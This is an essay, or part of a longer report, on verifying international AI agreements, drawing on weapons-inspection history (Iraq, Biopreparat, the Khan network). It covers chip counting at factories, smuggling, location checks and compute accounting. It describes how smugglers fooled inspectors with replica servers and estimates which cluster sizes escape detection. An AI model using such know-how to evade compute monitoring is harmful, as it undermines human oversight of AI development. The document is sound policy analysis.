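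More than 2,000 people had worked directly on Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and UNMOVIC calls access to them critical. An Iraqi agency controlled that access, and often said that people the inspectors wanted to see were dead or abroad. Employees spoke more freely after the regime fell. One told the American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) that Iraqi intelligence had for years run a laboratory inside Baghdad's central public health laboratory. Before a UN inspection in 1998, staff had moved its secret papers to the director's house.

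Inspectors also needed weapons knowledge of their own. In October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that the black stripes and unusual lining on some marked them as biological. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that few people, from very few countries, have hands-on experience of making such weapons.

### The Soviet programme that defectors exposed

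The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and soon afterwards founded Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

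Western governments had one strong hint of Soviet violations, a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists still found that plausible in the late 1980s. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

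British and American leaders then privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts were evasive, but the visitors now knew what to ask. At Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, a technician told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox virus, which international rules allowed the Soviet Union to keep only in Moscow. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme.

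The workforce of about 30,000 kept the secret for about fifteen years because many employees knew only their own task and few could travel. If one in ten, or 3,000 people, understood what the work was for, one revealing defection in fifteen years amounts to one per 45,000 person-years. Iraq's biological weapons group had about 18 members in the late 1980s. At the same rate, the chance of a disclosure within five years would have been about 0.2%. The share of people who knew is a guess, and scientists in a more open country would surely talk more. Even so, waiting for a defector is probably a poor way to find a small team.

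### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried more about whom its weapons scientists might work for than about what they would reveal. Many of the scientists went unpaid for months. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian projects in fields such as nuclear safety, vaccines and environmental monitoring. The centre paid them tax-free, and paid them directly so that institute directors could not keep the money. By its own count, it eventually supported more than 70,000 people.

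The number of people paid is easy to report, but it does not measure how many would otherwise have sold their skills. In 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many participants worked on their projects only part-time. The State Department did not monitor what they did with the rest of their working time, and it had no access to senior scientists at important institutes of the Russian defence ministry. In 2007 auditors reviewed a sample of projects in a related programme run by the US Department of Energy and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

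The best evidence that the money helped is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were less willing. But the centre did not award grants at random, so recipients may have had better prospects at home anyway. Scientists may also act differently from how they say they would in a survey about emigrating.

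Few former Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work on weapons abroad. One possible case is a foreign expert who, according to a 2011 IAEA report, helped Iran with explosives research from about 1996 to 2002. Press reports identified him as a former Soviet weapons scientist, and he denied working on weapons. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow funded peaceful research to give such scientists a reason to stay, and it may well have succeeded. It also gave foreign governments names, project reports and regular visits to institutes that had once been closed. But a scientist could take its money and still do secret work for Russia, because the centre required only that the funded project be peaceful. Russia left the centre in 2015.

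### The Khan network sold designs, parts and advice together

A well-placed employee can carry a great deal of knowledge across a border. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at a Dutch engineering firm that worked on uranium centrifuges, where he translated classified design documents. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he had centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. The list was nearly as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the components. Pakistan still needed several years to build a working enrichment plant.

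Khan later helped to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's purchases show what a buyer thought it needed. From 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 complete centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, uranium in the form that centrifuges process, and documents describing a bomb. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying parts for them diverted to Italy. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. It had never enriched any uranium, and much of the equipment was still in boxes.

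Khan's associates had apparently approached Iraq too. The documents from the chicken farm included an Iraqi memo of October 1990 about a middleman offering Khan's help with centrifuges and a bomb design. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, and the war began before anything came of it. In Libya, inspectors could ship the centrifuges out of the country, but they had no comparable way to deal with designs. Investigators later found electronic plans for a smaller warhead on computers belonging to network members in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed those files, but nobody knows how many copies exist.

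### Can a competent stranger design a weapon?

Libya failed despite having the documents, but the "Nth Country Experiment", which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began in 1964, seems to suggest the opposite. Livermore asked physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. Three took part, working two at a time. They rejected the simplest kind of bomb, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another, as too easy, and chose a plutonium bomb, which explosives have to compress very evenly. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. They finished after about three person-years of work. Dan Stober reported in *No Experience Necessary* (2003) that weapons experts concluded the device would probably have worked, with a yield comparable to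 that of the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die with them, and a country that wanted the weapon again would partly have to reinvent it. Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and by working with others, and that documents do not fully convey. American designers told them that computer models could not settle whether a new design would work, and that the necessary judgement took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the Soviet Union took about as long to test its first bomb as the Manhattan Project had, even though spies had supplied a detailed description of the American one.

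The Soviet comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet project also had to wait for its first plutonium. A better example is the United States' attempt in the 2000s to resume production of Fogbank, a classified warhead material. Government auditors found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant but at first could not make usable material. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients. Their predecessors had not known the impurity was important. The loss of this knowledge delayed production by at least a year, but a wealthy laboratory with old samples to study was able to recover it.

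Separating design from manufacture resolves part of the disagreement, because the Livermore physicists never had to obtain or cast plutonium, or shape explosives. But a conflict remains over design. If designing a bomb takes years beside an experienced colleague, the three novices should have failed. Two advantages help to explain why they did not. They needed only a crude weapon that worked, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers were making compact thermonuclear warheads with little margin for error. They also got reliable feedback from the experts who answered their questions, while a secret team would have to get it from its own experiments.

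Evidence from biological weapons programmes supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more clearly. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet Union sent written procedures and experienced staff to a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant still took years to produce a weapon. Aum had money and trained scientists and faced no inspectors, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin injured nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy also harms these programmes, because managers who split up teams to prevent leaks stop them from learning from one another. A verification system could therefore slow a project by forcing it to stay secret, even if the system never detects it.

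Iraq fits this argument only in part. UNSCOM called its biological achievements "remarkable" for a programme that had lasted five years. With a small group of specialists and fermenters taken from veterinary and animal-feed plants, Iraq produced about 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin. Ouagrham-Gormley is less impressed, and she has a point about quality. Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had produced dried agent, which keeps longer and spreads better, and its bombs dispersed agent poorly. These weaknesses would matter more to a general than to inspectors enforcing a ban on stockpiles, who would measure quantity.

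### Laws against spreading knowledge

The Livermore physicists started from public sources, yet their work was secret as soon as they wrote it down. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. Under the usual reading, the rule covers even an idea that a private citizen works out alone. Outsiders cannot always know what the rule forbids, because the full list of restricted information is secret.

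The government put the born-secret rule to its main test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews, factory tours and published articles, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his account. In March the government persuaded a federal judge to block publication, but by going to court it also revealed that Morland was broadly right. The order held for about six months, during which a researcher pointed out that sensitive reports had been on the shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's public library. In September a newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much the same information as Morland's article, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether the rule was constitutional.

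The United States tried a different kind of control on cryptography, the science of secret codes. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it. Companies could usually export ordinary products only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys with about eight days of spare computing time. The rules covered software on a disk but not printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

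By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Courts were also beginning to treat source code as constitutionally protected speech. The government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. While they lasted, the controls kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products, because firms with factories, licences and shareholders obeyed them, and large companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. The controls did not stop foreign experts from learning cryptography, and a determined individual could evade them with a scanner.

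### What people and knowledge can add to verification

Every programme described here needed skilled staff, so people meet the first section's test of necessity, but they fail its test of counting. Only 18 people formed the core of Iraq's biological programme, and two people at a time designed the Livermore bomb, so a list that covers 99% of a country's specialists could omit a whole team. Where someone works is also weak evidence of what the work is for, since thousands of Biopreparat's employees were ordinary microbiologists on paper.

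People are much more useful as witnesses. In Iraq, their statements carried most weight when inspectors could compare them with shipping records, and the technician at Vector spoke to visitors whom a defector had already briefed. Inspectors cannot count on defections, but they can insist on private interviews and protect those who talk. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) includes interviews and whistleblowers among the ways to check a ban on AI research, but expects such research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Witnesses may also deter violations. Kamel and other senior Iraqis told the UN that inspections had discouraged them from restarting banned work, although they had some reason to flatter the inspectors.

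Knowledge is even harder to monitor. Inspectors cannot count copies of a design or establish that someone has forgotten it. Legal controls worked best on organisations that wanted to stay within the law, and they delayed publication more than they prevented it. Tacit knowledge is easier to limit because people have to practise to acquire and keep it. That practice often needs a laboratory, materials or test equipment, which inspectors can look for. This advantage disappears if a forbidden experiment needs only equipment that thousands of people already own.

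## How does AI development differ from a weapons programme?

Iraq kept obstructing UN inspectors in the late 1990s, after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what else the inspectors might have learned. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the security office that hid weapons work also guarded him. Inspectors who searched that office for weapons could have learned how to reach him. Iraq refused the access that would have proved its compliance because it would also have endangered the government, and Washington took the refusal as a sign of guilt.

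### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman start from a puzzle. Weapons are expensive, so rivals should prefer to agree on limits and save the money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can usually prove what it is doing by letting the other side look. Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it, and it assumes the following:

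- The two states have a real conflict of interest, and new weapons would win the arming state a better settlement.
- Arming takes time and may fail.
- The watching state may notice the arming through its own spies and satellites, and inspections raise the chance that it will.
- Inspections may also teach the watching state things that would help it in a war or an arms race.
- The watching state can respond to cheating with force, sanctions or weapons of its own, but each response is costly.

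An agreement has to make cheating unprofitable. A simplified version of their condition shows how much detection that takes. Let *G* be what a state gains, compared with complying, from a violation that goes unnoticed, and *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection, *d*, is high enough that

*d* × *L* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *G*, which means *d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

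If a state would gain four times as much from cheating successfully as it would lose by getting caught, inspectors need at least an 80% chance of catching it to deter cheating. But the inspected state cannot safely reveal so much that the other side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If the most access it can safely give produces a 60% chance of detection, no level of access satisfies both sides, and the two governments will not reach an agreement even if both sincerely want one.

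In the model, the two states always reach an agreement if inspections reveal only whether the inspected state is complying, because that state then has no reason to limit access. This holds however tempting it is to cheat. An agreement also doesn't need inspections if spies and satellites can detect enough without them. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open docks, and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. France, which counted on British help against Germany, would then have learned how little help Britain could give.

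The trade-off is unlikely to be the only obstacle. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to sign. The 2019 model also assumes that a compliant state never sets off a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results, but that many would make an agreement hard to sustain, because a state could be punished despite complying. This matters for AI because lawful computing can look much like unlawful computing.

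### Placing missiles, biotechnology and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and they learn more that is unrelated to compliance when integration is high.

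Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they put cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in it. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

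Missiles in silos are at the opposite extreme. In 1964, talks on a missile freeze failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Integration was low because long-range rockets had only a few uses, all of them expensive.

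Military biotechnology is hard to tell apart from civilian work because some of the agents are microscopic and the equipment is ordinary. It is also hard to inspect in isolation because the industry reaches into medicine, food and farming. Nuclear technology falls in between. An enrichment plant for reactor fuel looks much like one for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear sites are fairly isolated from a country's other activities, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

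Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is a forecast from theory, because they left microprocessors out of their data as components rather than weapons. It also concerns military uses of AI, which may differ from civilian ones only in details of the code. A cap on training avoids the need to tell the two apart, because it treats civilian and military runs alike. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments in the interwar years could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been much easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but it might have done too much damage to the civilian economy. A training cap also restricts civilian work to make checking easier, though it leaves existing and smaller models in use.

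Under a cap, a large data centre is moderately distinguishable. Its chips, power supply and cooling make the building conspicuous, but an observer outside cannot tell training from inference. Under a rule about purpose, such as a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, it would be less distinguishable and closer to biotechnology. Integration is high under any rule. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be about as hard to distinguish, and about as highly integrated, as a fermenter.

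### Seven differences and their consequences

| Difference from a nuclear or missile programme | What it asks of a design |
|---|---|
| Companies own and use the technology | National laws that bind companies, and equal inspection of competitors |
| The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Records made while the chips are running |
| Anyone who holds a model can copy it almost for free | Detection before training ends |
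| No test explosion gives a violation away | Several independent checks before the model exists |
| A fixed limit allows more capable models as methods improve | A quick way to revise the limit |
| A few firms make the chips | Registration at the factory, started early |
| The first to succeed may keep the lead | Fast detection, with penalties agreed in advance |

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that these companies may undervalue national interests. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. A treaty binds states, so each member would need laws requiring its developers, cloud providers and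 data-centre operators to keep records and admit inspectors. Companies will worry about falling behind foreign competitors. Countries without nuclear weapons had the same worry about their power industries in the 1960s, and Baker recounts how the nuclear-armed states eased it by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

Inspectors can tell from a uranium sample how far it was enriched, even months later, but a chip keeps no such trace of its past work, so they need records made at the time. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider this problem fatal. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein in one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training.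 Dodge and Hochberg say that nobody can inspect or cap the use of chips, yet they want strict export controls that cover cloud access and chips already sold. Enforcing those controls would take much of the same tracking as a training limit. Their evidence does show how poor that tracking is today. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

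Inspectors could watch engineers destroy a missile, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a model. Daley concludes that a system that finds a forbidden run only after the model exists "provides information, not a warning". A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 17 days on 100,000 H100s, or about one day on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A company is unlikely to use all its chips for a single run, because it would have to stop serving its customers, but monthly visits, the usual interval for plutonium metal, could still reveal a violation only after it was over. Monitoring therefore has to be continuous, at least at the largest sites.

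Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world, but engineers can test a model in the data centre where they trained it without anyone outside noticing. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. Inspectors therefore can't count on a later signal to expose a training run that chip records miss. Power data, intelligence or an employee has to reveal it while it is still under way.

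A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP will probably produce a much better model in 2040 than it does today, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more useful to a bomb-maker. Developers can also give a finished model new abilities by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A treaty therefore needs a body that can change the compute limit without a new round of ratification. That body would have to work much faster than the scientists who spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Lowering the limit also has a drawback, because it brings smaller and more numerous data centres under inspection, along with more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

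The chip supply chain is the one difference that clearly helps inspectors. If a few firms make all the advanced chips, inspectors can count them at the factory, much as they once counted missiles. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they want the United States to use them to keep AI capability from China and its allies. That policy may shorten how long inspectors can count chips this way, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own.

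If the first to succeed gained a lasting advantage, that would be the hardest difference for an agreement to handle. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side could still destroy the other, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance much. If a short lead in AI could become a permanent monopoly, *G* would be enormous, and *L* might be small because nobody could punish the winner. When *G* is 19 times *L*, the required chance of detection rises to 95%. Daley notes that the leader would also have little reason to join, since early warning mostly helps whoever is behind.

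Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on responses to violations, such as tighter inspections and suspended access to markets. But governments also have to be willing to use them. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and took no action that would have stopped the violations.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that reports that may look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set size and report how they use their chips. A series of these reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. AI tools can combine the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and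 power consumption. The inspected state also has to consider what future tools might extract from data it hands over now.

This creates a feedback loop. A state that fears these inferences provides less data, so its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Something similar happened in the debates over a nuclear test ban. Opponents assumed that a cheat could easily dig and conceal an underground cavity large enough to muffle an explosion. The technique was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

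Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. Inspectors should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Missile inspectors managed this for the narrow question of whether a missile was a banned SS-20 or a permitted SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by detecting the neutrons each gave off. Daley admits that nobody knows whether AI monitoring can achieve the same against a hostile government.

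The loop is plausible, but the essay gives no case in which better monitoring destroyed an agreement. Coe and Vaynman give an example of the opposite, crediting satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible. Satellites, however, do not need the other side's permission. Better analysis of data that a state hands over voluntarily can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. In the earlier example, inspectors needed an 80% chance of detection and could safely get only 60%. If new software raised the 60% to 85% using the same records, an agreement would become possible, unless the software extracted so many secrets that the inspected state withheld half the records. Which effect is larger depends on how much irrelevant information the records contain, so filterability is the right thing to ask for.

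Harack and colleagues are more hopeful that engineers can provide a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. They propose that both sides build and inspect a neutral data centre, where software would check each side's computations and release only the verdict. They expect the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets to be workable for most of the agreements they studied, even if developers can spread training across many sites and armies use AI for secret work. They make an exception for detailed rules on AI in weapons. They concede that no system will be perfect and that building this one could take several years.

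Such a system would hide the contents of a computation but not the existence of a data centre or the power it draws. Revealing these facts may matter less than Daley fears. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does a state no harm if foreign intelligence already knows everything it would reveal, and satellites can see large data centres. The timing of experiments is harder to observe from outside, so that part of Daley's worry remains, as does the political question of how much doubt a government should accept.

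Baker argues that, with the right preparations, the remaining problems would resemble problems that nuclear inspectors have handled. Nearly every state disclosed its nuclear power facilities, and the two superpowers disclosed their nuclear weapon bases to each other. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design. An IAEA report that Baker quotes found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970.

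These precedents are encouraging about locations and visits. But the preparations Baker has in mind include affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and most of Daley's doubts concern such checks. Baker also considers only large-scale training on specialised chips. Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests another reason for caution, because inspecting a data centre could expose more kinds of secrets than inspecting a nuclear plant, where an inspector who sees too much learns mainly about nuclear technology. A data centre may hold a bank's records, an AI laboratory's next model and an army's intelligence analysis.

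Governments can do something about that last problem because they have some say in what shares a building. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Governments could go further and require the largest training runs to take place in buildings used for nothing else. Inspectors would then be exposed to fewer secrets, and companies could no longer use customer traffic to hide training. The drawback is that companies would lose the freedom to move chips between training and serving customers. Planning for this before the data centres are built would be cheaper than rearranging them after a treaty is signed.

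## Can inspectors count AI chips and tell what they are used for?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that relies on counting AI chips at the few factories that make them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI but lets people keep using existing models.

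The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a model that predates the treaty could use at most 10²³ FLOP. These are tight limits, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

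The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one building or on one fast network to keep them at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, and only this one would gather chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

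Why 16? If the chips achieve half of their rated 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, the largest legal unmonitored cluster performs

16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Its owner could reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which a run needs approval, in about seven days, but would have to train without a break for about two years to exceed the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### From the factory to a registered building

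A modern AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms make most of the memory. Inspectors at these plants could count processors and memory stacks separately and compare the totals. If the memory firms had shipped enough for a million chips but the processor plants had declared 800,000, the firms would have to explain the difference.

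Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. But the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and the draft suggests copying that.

After packaging and testing, the chips go into servers, and inspectors would follow them to a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would keep a register of chip types, locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could write chips off and repair them later.

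Sales are harder to follow. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy from server builders, distributors or a scattered network of small resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). An auditor can pick chips at random and compare the licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse records for each. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness because people forge documents and hide behind obscure companies. They rate site visits as highly effective, but an inspector needs the same paperwork to know which serial numbers should be at the site.

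Inspectors at TSMC would also miss the chips that China makes itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Under their draft, any plant that inspectors could not monitor, including those in China, would have to stop making AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a complete American ban on sales to China could speed up the development of competing Chinese processors, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). He has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but if he is right, a ban could increase the share of the world's chips made in factories that foreign inspectors have never entered.

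### Losing track of chips after a sale

American export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained them. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this at the time. On 3 December 2026 Huang admitted to a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said the leak was with "our customers' customers' customer".

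Smugglers move large quantities of AI chips. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes charges in Taiwan over 74 smuggled servers worth about $40 million, and an American case against employees of the server maker Super Micro involving $510 million worth of servers. Grunewald told Transformer that a single shipment can contain 10,000 chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled into China at between 100,000 and one million H100s, a tenfold range that reflects how little people outside the trade know about it.

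Site visits did not always help. In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can counter this by checking that the machines work, that the labels have not been tampered with and that the people they meet are who they claim to be. Another idea is to ask owners to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner with only replicas cannot do.

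Treaty inspectors would have some advantages over Nvidia. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that it often leaves these to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. When Nvidia could not inspect some shipments to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, it put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Under a treaty, refusing an inspection would itself be a violation, and the host government would be accountable for it.

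Inspectors can also check remotely roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network traffic can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

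Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and unintrusive, although it cannot locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, because a well-resourced government might extract a chip's key and use it to answer from another machine. The two assessments are compatible because a smuggling ring probably cannot break into a chip's secure hardware, but a major power might, and a treaty has to work against major powers.

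Location checks were only starting to be used by December 2026. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would mandate them, was still before Congress. Seattle Chinese Times reports that Nvidia planned to make them mandatory for certain overseas cloud customers. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, also told senators that the company was deploying tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. None of these measures would cover Chinese chips, and owners of older Nvidia chips could decline the software update that tracking needs.

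### How small a cluster can outsiders find?

Inspectors also have to look for unregistered data centres, and how easily they can find one depends mostly on its size. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs its own substation and heavy transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. A thousand chips need 0.7 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory.

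The table shows how hard MIRI thinks a cluster of each size is to find and how long that cluster would need for a forbidden run. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed, as in the 16-chip example.

| H100-equivalents | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
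| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Hard | 2 years | 200 years |

A cluster small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone would find it. Each time better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit, more clusters would be able to exceed it and might go undetected.

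The detection column records expert judgement, not trial results. It may be too pessimistic about smaller clusters, because a government searching its own territory can go beyond satellite images by requiring owners to report their chips, demanding sales records from distributors and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. The draft sets a timetable for this: clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

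That works if the government wants to find the chips. A government hiding a project could search badly on purpose, so foreign inspectors would need to check some of the sales records themselves and visit sites that use suspicious amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one.

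### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know about every chip in a building, they still have to establish that none of them is training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, which works like a financial audit. The operator logs every job, inspectors check a sample of the entries, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

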